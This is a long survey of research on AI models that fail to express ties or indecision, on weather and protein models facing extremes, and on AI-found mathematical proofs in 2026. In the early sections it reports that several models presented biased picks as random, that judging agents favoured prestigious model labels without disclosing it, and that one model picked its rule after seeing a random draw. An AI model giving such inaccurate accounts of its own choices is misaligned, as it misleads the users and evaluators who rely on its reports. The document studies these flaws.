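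Most models presented their picks as random. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed bias at lower reasoning settings but not at their highest. Low-scoring activities tended to be risky, costly or controversial, so the scores might partly reflect what the models considered good for the friends, even though the friends had asked for a random pick. Betley and colleagues found that the models' own preferences usually explained the picks better, though the two were closely related.

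Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found a similar pattern in questions about social groups. A typical question is whether a school should hire Mary or James, with no information about either. The researchers asked each question twice, with the names in opposite orders. A model that chooses at random will pick the same person both times in half of the cases. When they described their choices as random, most of the ten models picked the same person both times in more than half of the cases. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5-27B did so in 76% of them.

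They found these claims by searching for keywords, which is crude, so they also tested the models by telling them to answer randomly. On one set of questions about stereotypes, this instruction reduced the gap between Llama 3.1 70B's stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices only from 61 percentage points to 59. For gpt-oss-120B, the gap fell from 65 points to 3. This does not prove that gpt-oss-120B chose at random, because each group is option A half the time, so a model that always picked option A would have a gap of zero.

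### Saying that options are equal

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They added that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. In each case the Tenits were worth more, so these choices don't show that people prefer Tenits.

The models then chose between a sure payment and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal odds. A sure payment of 10 in either currency is worth the same as the lottery, but the models took it more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen. When Yechiam and Tarabeih swapped the names of the currencies, the bias switched too. GPT-4o inferred in every query that people preferred the currency they had chosen. It could have answered that it had no preference, but it chose an option in 96.5%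 of cases. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Researchers now often save time by having one AI model judge another's answers, and ties arise there too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, which produced pairs of similar answers. They then asked several models to compare each pair in both orders, with the option of declaring a tie. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and an early Claude model 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer that came first.

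Lianmin Zheng and colleagues suggest counting a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders and recording a draw otherwise. This is sensible, but such a draw could mean either that the answers are equally good or that the judge cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

Labels can also influence which of several similar answers a model chooses. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers and asked them to pick the best answer to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to four models. An unbiased judge would therefore have picked each label about equally often, even if some answers were better. The agents favoured the labels of more capable models, and they didn't mention the labels in any of the reports that Betley and colleagues checked. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias.

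### Noticing that a question has no definite answer

If a person ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d, we can't tell from the ranking whether they prefer a and d together or b and c together, because the first pair contains both the best item and the worst. This differs from a tie between equally preferred options, because the person may strongly prefer one pair. In both cases, though, a definite answer goes beyond the evidence.

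*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120B on many such questions. The models did far worse on these than on similar questions that had an answer. When comparing bundles of items, all four almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned that they were assuming the best item should decide the choice.

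On another type of question, different models made opposite errors. Hosseini and colleagues gave them a list of comparisons, such as "a is better than b" and "b is better than c", and asked whether one item was better than another. To answer, a model must look for a chain of comparisons linking the two. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer when no chain existed. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120B often stopped searching too early and answered that the items could not be compared when they could. A model that often answers "it can't be determined" may therefore be failing to find answers that exist.

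Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" had mixed effects for the same reason. It helped Gemini identify questions without an answer, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the question had one.

The same thing happened with matching problems, in which a model has to pair up two groups so that no two people would rather be with each other than with their partners. If people can rank several partners equally, the strictest versions of this requirement are sometimes impossible to meet. When the models were allowed to report that no solution existed, they identified more of the impossible cases but also reported that some solvable ones had no solution.

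Letting the models write code helped with the matching problems, at least when the groups were small, but not with the bundles, where every answer to the undetermined questions was still wrong. The models wrote their assumption into the program, which applied it without error.

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 data sets that included unanswerable, underspecified and subjective questions. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science.

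The share of questions that a model declines is a poor measure of its neutrality, because a model that declines often may still be biased when it does answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues added the option "prefer not to answer" to their questions about social groups. On one set of questions, the models chose it between 80% and nearly 100% of the time. On another, which asked who was more likely to have made a toxic statement, they chose it much less often, and most of the models blamed men in almost every remaining case. On the first set, the bias in the remaining choices shrank for most of the models, so Marcuzzi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the option makes little difference to the choices models make when they do answer.

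### What people do when they may decline to choose

People don't always have a preference either. Foster cites an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which 29% of participants paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin choose between two lotteries.

In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), Duncan McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some participants could also choose to flip a coin. McElfresh and colleagues wrote down several possible reasons for doing this as mathematical models. A person may flip a coin because:

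- the patients seem about equally deserving
- neither patient seems a good enough candidate
- each patient is better in some respect, such as age or number of dependants, and the person can't weigh one respect against the other.

Only the first of these is a tie in the usual sense. Any small advantage should break an exact tie, but making one patient slightly younger may not settle the matter for someone who can't weigh age against dependants. An AI system that assumes everyone who flips a coin considers the options equal will therefore misread some people.

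*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and people decide which patient should receive a kidney. Unlike people, the models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip. Supervised fine-tuning on a small number of examples often brought their use of the coin flip closer to people's. This suggests the models could express indecision but had learned not to.

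### Why training discourages indecision

Models may fail to express ties partly because of how developers grade them. Adam Kalai and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has narrowed a question down to two equally likely answers, guessing earns half a point on average and admitting uncertainty earns nothing, so a developer who trains for high scores will get a model that guesses. A grader that expects a single answer may also give no credit for "either".

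Yang and Zhang also suspect reinforcement learning on questions with a single right answer. Such training probably contributes, but it can't be the whole cause. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. The table gives the average distance between the mix of answers requested and the mix the model produced. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 0.4 means 40% of the answers would have to change to match the request.

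| Latest stage of training | Distance from the requested mix |
|---|---|
| Original training on text | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| Training on comparisons between answers | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | 0.44 |

Most of the increase came before the reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues also compared two models derived from the same Qwen model. More training on ordinary text and code left the distance about the same (0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original), while training to follow instructions raised it to 0.54.

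Learning patterns from text can't fully explain why these models fail to express ties. Log loss rewards a model for giving tied answers equal probability, and the original models came closer to the requested mix, although they were far from accurate. Later training made the problem much worse. One plausible reason is that supervised fine-tuning usually provides one worked answer per request, so the examples don't show that a different answer would have been just as good.

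Comparisons between answers can hide ties too. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then use its scores to train the language model. In the standard method, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If many people judged the same two equal answers and split evenly, the scores would be equal. But usually only one person judges each pair, and without a tie option that person has to pick a winner, so training pushes the two scores apart.

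Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people tend to favour the more familiar wording when they break ties. If people chose at random, these errors would mostly cancel out over many pairs. When two answers are otherwise equal, training on these biased judgements raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add to 1. With a power of 5, for example, a split of 60% to 40% becomes 88% to 12%.

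Reinforcement learning can concentrate probability even when the reward treats two answers alike. In the simplest case, a model has one adjustable number for each possible answer, and each update changes that number in proportion to

current probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose answers A and B are both right and earn a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. The model gives A a probability of 30%, B 20% and the wrong answers 50% in total, so the average reward is 0.5. The update is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B. A gains more than B only because it was already more common, and its lead grows with each update.

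### Remedies

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it can't balance them when nearly all the probability is on one answer. For some of the mixes that Jang and colleagues requested, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than a million times as probable as the next. They calculate that turning such odds into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the software allows at most 2.

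Supplying randomness from outside the model works much better. When Foster gave the six models a tool that returns random numbers, the average error in their choice frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Even perfectly random choices would have shown an error of 1.3–2.5 points over that number of trials. The seed strings of Nagarajan and colleagues also supply outside randomness, but they require special training.

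A tool helps only if the model uses it properly. In Foster's game, Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98% of decisions when the two moves were equally good, but in only 7% when one move offered a bigger prize, even though the best strategy still required a random choice. GPT-5.5's use of the clock showed that a model can choose its rule after seeing the draw. It is safer to have the surrounding software fix the rule and make the draw. If the model's probabilities are visible, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) recommends keeping only those of the valid options, rescaling them to add up to 1 and drawing from the result. This removes invalid answers but keeps the model's bias among the valid ones, so an even draw still needs a separate random number generator.

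Users cannot learn from any of this that there was a tie, so it is better to ask the model for the probabilities themselves. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70–30 mix, it returned the same answer in all 200 attempts but described the mix correctly. Describing it was easy, because the request had stated the probabilities. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When GPT-4o played a series of different respondents, its answers were at an average distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when it estimated the share of people who would give each answer. For creative writing, Jiayi Zhang and colleagues used a related method in which the model lists several answers with their probabilities, and this made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

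Prompts are less reliable when a model has to detect the problem by itself. Hosseini and colleagues gave models examples and told them not to make assumptions, but neither method reliably solved the problem.

Changing the rewards addresses the cause more directly. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. Guessing between two equally likely answers loses one point on average, so it is better to answer "I don't know". This stops the model from guessing, but "I don't know" doesn't show that the model had narrowed the question down to two answers.

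Mehul Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), train models to state a confidence q with each answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If a model picks one of two equally likely answers, its average reward is 0 at a stated confidence of 100% and 0.25, the highest possible, at 50%. In their experiments, this training made stated confidence much more accurate without reducing the number of correct answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it less accurate. A user who sees "heads, 50%" for a coin toss can infer that tails is equally likely. With more than two possible answers, a single confidence figure doesn't show whether one other answer is equally likely or many others are each unlikely.

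Researchers can also alter a trained model directly. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, looked for parameters that matter more when a prompt asks for creativity than when it asks for precision, and made them larger. In six small open models, this produced more varied answers, and people rated the suggested uses for everyday objects as more original and surprising but less useful. A model handles a tie well only if the added answers are as good as the first, so greater variety alone is not enough.

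## Weather and protein models checked against nature

People who test language models usually have to guess whether a problem was in the training data. Testing weather models involves less guesswork, because they learn from a public record of past weather and testers can compare their forecasts with the weather that follows. For protein models, testers can compare predictions with laboratory experiments. These models also struggle to extrapolate and to express ties. For example, a heatwave can be hotter than any in the training data, and today's observations can be compatible with several very different forecasts for next week.

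These models are in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) reports that on 1 July 2025 it began running an AI system alongside its physics-based model. The AI system issues 51 forecasts at a time.

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each output back in as the next input. A physics-based model instead solves equations for how air moves, heats up and cools.

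### Withholding the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled what a weather model had seen. They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on five versions of the record from 1979 to 2015:

- the full record
- the record without strong tropical cyclones (roughly Category 3 to 5)
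- a record of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 cyclones of roughly Category 5 from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The withheld storms had pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa), and the test storms fell below 970 hPa.

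The models trained on strong cyclones forecast the test storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the models trained without them, central pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they would have warned of a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. The missing storms are the best explanation for these errors, because all the models had the same design and loss function, and training on a smaller record did no harm when it still included the strong storms. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because the models did equally well on average global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones.

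The training data for these models still included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, so low pressure itself was not new to them. But those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from the heat released when water vapour condenses, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The test storms therefore had a combination of values that was new to the models.

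Transfer between oceans worked better. Models trained on strong cyclones from other regions, but none from the western Pacific, predicted that all 13 Pacific test storms would intensify. For 3 of them, these models did about as well as models trained on all the data.

The same kind of transfer may explain how Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecast the heavy rain behind Dubai's floods of April 2024. Rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. They argue that GraphCast learned from those storms, which they call translocation, rather than extrapolating from weaker rain in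 Dubai. This is plausible but not proven, since they did not retrain GraphCast without those storms. Another model, FuXi, was trained on the same storms but forecast less than 33 mm.

### Blurred forecasts and separate futures

Many AI weather models, including GraphCast, are trained to minimize squared error, so they tend to predict the average of the possible futures. This average looks like real weather one day ahead, when the futures are still similar, but by fifteen days averaging has smoothed away most of the detail. Averaging can also produce weather that occurs in none of the futures, such as a calm day when the wind will blow hard from either the east or the west.

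Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, used a diffusion model to avoid this. Given the two most recent states of the atmosphere, GenCast generates one possible state 12 hours ahead. It repeats this 30 times, with new random noise each time, to produce a 15-day forecast. Each new run gives another possible future, and a set of these forecasts is called an ensemble. If a storm hits the coast in 15 of 50 forecasts, the estimated chance is 30%. An ensemble can therefore express a tie, unless someone averages it into a single forecast.

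ECMWF also produces ensembles by running its physics-based model many times with slight variations. GenCast scored better than that ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast length.

The main score in that comparison was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. Lower is better. Suppose the temperature will be either 20 or 30 degrees, with equal odds:

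| Ensemble | Average distance from the outcome | Half the average distance between forecasts | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All at 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half at 20, half at 30 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The score rewards an ensemble that represents the tie, so it can also serve as a loss function. ECMWF trains its AI ensemble this way (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). During training, the network produces two forecasts from different random noise, and the software scores the pair. The trained network then needs one run per forecast step, whereas a diffusion model needs many.

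An ensemble scored on each place and variable separately could get every separate probability right and still combine them wrongly, like the model that answered AA when the right answers were AB and BA. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, checked for this in FGN, a Google DeepMind model trained on CRPS. Stronger cyclones should have both faster winds and lower central pressure. After correcting for errors in the typical size of the winds and pressures, they found that the two varied together in FGN much as in the reference data.

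Forecasters also check calibration. In a well-calibrated forecast, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and the spread of the ensemble matches the size of its errors. Price and colleagues found GenCast to be about as well calibrated as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, or better.

A model can pass these checks without behaving like the atmosphere. In physics-based models, a tiny change to the starting state grows very quickly (the butterfly effect). *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no such rapid growth in typical AI weather models and attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In a version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one hour at a time, small changes grew more realistically, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps.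 The 24-hour version predicted better but was further from the physics, like the network that learned ellipses instead of Newton's force.

### Record heat, cold and wind

When a model's forecast is too cool on a record hot day, the model may be unable to extrapolate, or it may have averaged a record with the more ordinary days that were also possible. A 2026 dispute centres on these two explanations.

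*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. It defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. By that definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, counting each grid point and time separately.

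The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. A forecast capped exactly at the old record would be 2 degrees too low for a heatwave that beat the record by 2 degrees, and 5 degrees too low for one that beat it by 5.

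In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this compares an average with a single possible future. HRES can reach extremes that an average smooths out, and testing only on days when a record occurred favours forecasts that predict extremes. As evidence, they compare HRES with the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which relies on the same physics. On heat records, HRES was hotter than that average more than 80% of the time and had a much lower error.

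This objection is strong, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues found the largest differences in short-range forecasts, which have the least uncertainty to average over. HRES also still distinguished records from other days better after they raised and lowered the forecasts by various amounts, which should partly correct for smoothing.

A fairer test compares ensembles with ensembles. Wessel and colleagues did this for 2022 heat records over land, using FGN and a version of GenCast adapted for daily forecasting. They also included the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction fitted to its past errors. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not).

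| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast | Error of the average forecast on records | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C | |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 21% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C | 24% |

(The ranges cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. Wessel and colleagues give one combined range for the errors in the last three rows.)

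The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, so many of the original ensemble's misses came from ordinary errors that a simple correction can fix. The AI models' lead over the original ensemble therefore doesn't prove that they extrapolate well, but their heat forecasts showed little sign of a cap. Records happened about 0.97 times as often as FGN's probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the physics-based ensemble.

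The reference data used in these comparisons are also uncertain. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's analysis of the weather contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis for their main results. When they used ERA5 instead, the AI models were no longer consistently better. The AI models did better again when the forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but 50–52% of station records were still hotter than every AI forecast. For the physics-based ensemble, the figure was 62–63%.

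The newer models have improved forecasts of a cyclone's location more than forecasts of its strength. Chalumeau and colleagues found that for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble was more accurate on these.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than data-driven models. But only a few of those studies examined records, nearly all with models trained on squared loss, and the review does not cover the results of Wessel and colleagues. For record heat at a particular place, the evidence now favours AI ensembles. This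 may be because the training data include similar heat elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would forecast heat beyond anything recorded in the world.

### Proteins with two shapes

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It also uses an alignment, a set of related sequences placed side by side. Two positions that tend to change together across related proteins probably touch in the folded protein.

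Some proteins, called fold switchers, can fold into two or more stable shapes from the same sequence. Some move back and forth between shapes, while others switch in response to a signal. All of these shapes are correct, even if one is more common, so a full answer would include them all. AlphaFold normally returns only one, with high confidence, according to *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*.

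Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 to look for the second shape of fold-switching proteins. AlphaFold succeeded for 35% of the fold switchers that were probably in its training data and for one of the seven outside it. Seven proteins are too few to establish that the two rates differ, but even 35% is low for structures that AlphaFold was probably trained on.

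Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, ran a test much like the one with withheld cyclones. They tested CFold, which has AlphaFold2's design but was trained on a more limited set of structures, on eight fold switchers whose second shape AlphaFold2 had predicted. CFold mostly failed to find the second shapes that were missing from its training data. Because the two networks share a design, this is better evidence that AlphaFold2 had recalled those shapes.

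One attempted remedy is to give AlphaFold fewer related sequences. The alignment of these sequences usually contains stronger evidence for the common shape, and removing some of them can let AlphaFold predict the other shape. But predictions may become less accurate, especially with fewer than 30 sequences, according to *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*. A user who gets several shapes with this method also needs a way to tell a real second shape from a mistake.

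Newer models can generate many shapes for one protein, but this has not solved the problem. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, finds that deep learning models readily predict the common shape but often struggle with the alternative. *Fold-switching proteins*, a review from 2025, reports that AlphaFold3, other diffusion models and protein language models do not consistently find both shapes. These models can miss the second shape even when the alignment clearly contains evidence for it, so missing information can't be the whole cause.

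Diffusion models can draw several answers for both weather and proteins, but they work better for weather. The training data probably account for much of the difference. The weather record contains many similar days that led to different weather, while a protein's entry in the training data usually shows one shape, which gives a model little evidence that a second exists.

### New materials that were not really new

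Researchers also train models to predict the properties of materials, such as how stable a crystal is. To test extrapolation, they often withhold from training every material that contains a certain element, or every crystal with a certain kind of structure. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Models did well on most of the tests, even fairly simple models built from decision trees.

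Inside a model, each material is represented by numbers that can be used to compare where the test and training materials lie. In most tests, the training data already covered the region where the test materials lay, so the models only had to interpolate. The tests with poor results consisted mainly of materials outside the region the training data covered, and on those tests, more training data helped little or even made results worse.

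Predictions for an element withheld from training can be easy because the model may still receive the element's properties, such as its size and how strongly it attracts electrons. If strontium is missing from the training data, calcium and barium remain, and strontium lies between them on many of these properties.

Some successes elsewhere are therefore weaker evidence of extrapolation. Dubai's rainfall was a record for the city but not for the hemisphere, and a model that solves a larger map or an unpublished game may have seen something similar in the respects that matter. Conversely, a failure to extrapolate can be mistaken for a failure to interpolate. The pressure of the withheld cyclones was within the range of the training data, so someone who checked only pressure would have called the test interpolation.

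Dismissing every success of this kind as interpolation would be too harsh, though. A model's internal numbers can place a new material among familiar ones because the model has learned what they have in common, and learning that is a large part of what people want from extrapolation. Whether the training data cover a case also depends on which measurements researchers choose, as in the argument about convex hulls, so they should choose them before seeing which tests a model fails. Otherwise they can always find measurements that make the failures look new and the successes look familiar.

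## The record of new results found by AI

Felin and Sako argue in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column in CACM, that AI has "no mechanism" for generating unique outputs well beyond its training data, because a model's outputs are a function of its inputs and those inputs are past data. They argue that people can reason against the data. Experts dismissed the idea behind Airbnb, and no data suggested that strangers would rent each other's homes, but the founders experimented until they had produced the evidence themselves. Felin and Sako think nobody can automate these steps.

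Their evidence about AI comes from simple tests that models failed around 2024, including the puzzle about Alice's sisters, letter sequences in a rearranged alphabet, and an early version of the ARC puzzles. Some of this evidence is out of date, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the much newer ARC-AGI-3 show. Failures by particular models also can't prove that no model has such a mechanism, though a single success would prove that some system does.

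The general argument also has a gap. A pocket calculator's output is a function of its input, but the calculator correctly adds numbers that nobody has added before. How far a model can go beyond its data depends on which function it has learned. A model that can run programs or experiments also receives new data as it works, much as Airbnb's founders did.

Open problems in mathematics test the claim directly, because the training data can't contain a solution that nobody had found. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that it did so in one attempt. Solutions to more famous problems followed in the autumn.

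### A new code for Unique Games

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presented results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counted 372 results, while Williams puts the number at 706.

The conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable can take one of many values. Each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines what the other should be. In some puzzles, nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture is that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would give fast methods for a wide range of problems that seem to have none. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard.

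Proofs in this area typically encode each value as a long string of bits, so that a test can catch errors by reading only a few of the bits. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The code is recursive and differs from the two that researchers already had, the long code and the short code.

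The proof also depends on earlier work. Moshkovitz complained that the paper names many previous results without explaining why they apply, even though some theorems seem to rule out such uses. Three computer scientists were also making progress on the problem, and they rushed to publish a milestone of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

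People seem to have steered the model very little. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). People still chose the problems, and OpenAI's statement doesn't cover every result.

### Answers that experts did not expect

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis agrees with what most specialists already believed, but other AI results contradicted prevailing opinion. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently perform any operation if given the right classical oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions instantly. The October release included a proof that it can. Aaronson writes that most people in the field had expected the opposite. This counts against the view that only people can reason against what everyone believes,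 although a mathematical proof is a much narrower achievement than starting a company.

On 4 December, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the papers construct "exotic" spheres. Stretching and bending can turn an exotic sphere into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but no way of doing so is smooth in both directions. The main result has a computer-checked proof in Lean.

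Nobody had ever found an exotic four-dimensional sphere, so the model could not have copied one from its training data, but it could have learned the methods mathematicians have used since the 1950s to construct exotic spheres in other dimensions. Topologists have had little time to work out which parts of the new construction come from those methods, and it is not yet clear how much people guided the model.

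### From zeros to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes up to n differs from a known estimate by not much more than √n.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% do. Claude's method built on decades of earlier research, but James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. According to TechSpot, people contributed little to the search, mostly encouragement such as telling the model to "keep going".

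The November proof of the full hypothesis involved much more guidance. In an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes having Claude combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guiding it to the corresponding full-sized problem. From there, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me".

The starting point was old. Sergei Stepanov had found an argument for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In outline, it counts the solutions of an equation like this:

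1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and make each of these a repeated zero. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3.
2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats.
3. If the degree is 1,000 and every solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions.

The repeated zeros make the bound strong. Differentiating a polynomial shows whether a zero is repeated, because the slope is also zero at a repeated zero. But nobody can differentiate a whole number in this way, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to the primes.

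The new proof replaces the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To bound a weighted count of primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both old, but using the lifts to supply what the argument lacked was new.

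Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a 265-page working guide that lists the published results the proof uses. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't yet prove them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

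Two days after the release, Marcus wrote that the proof was 250,000 pages long and, as far as Marcus had heard, introduced no new techniques or concepts. That page count turned out to be a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later gave the real figure as 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. A version posted on 25 November has 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original 17 million.

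The point about techniques is harder to settle. Alpöge's description contradicts it, but Alpöge is not a neutral judge. Williams thought the proof was too long and rough to tell whether its ideas would help elsewhere. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Alpöge's description is accurate, the proof contains at least a new connection.

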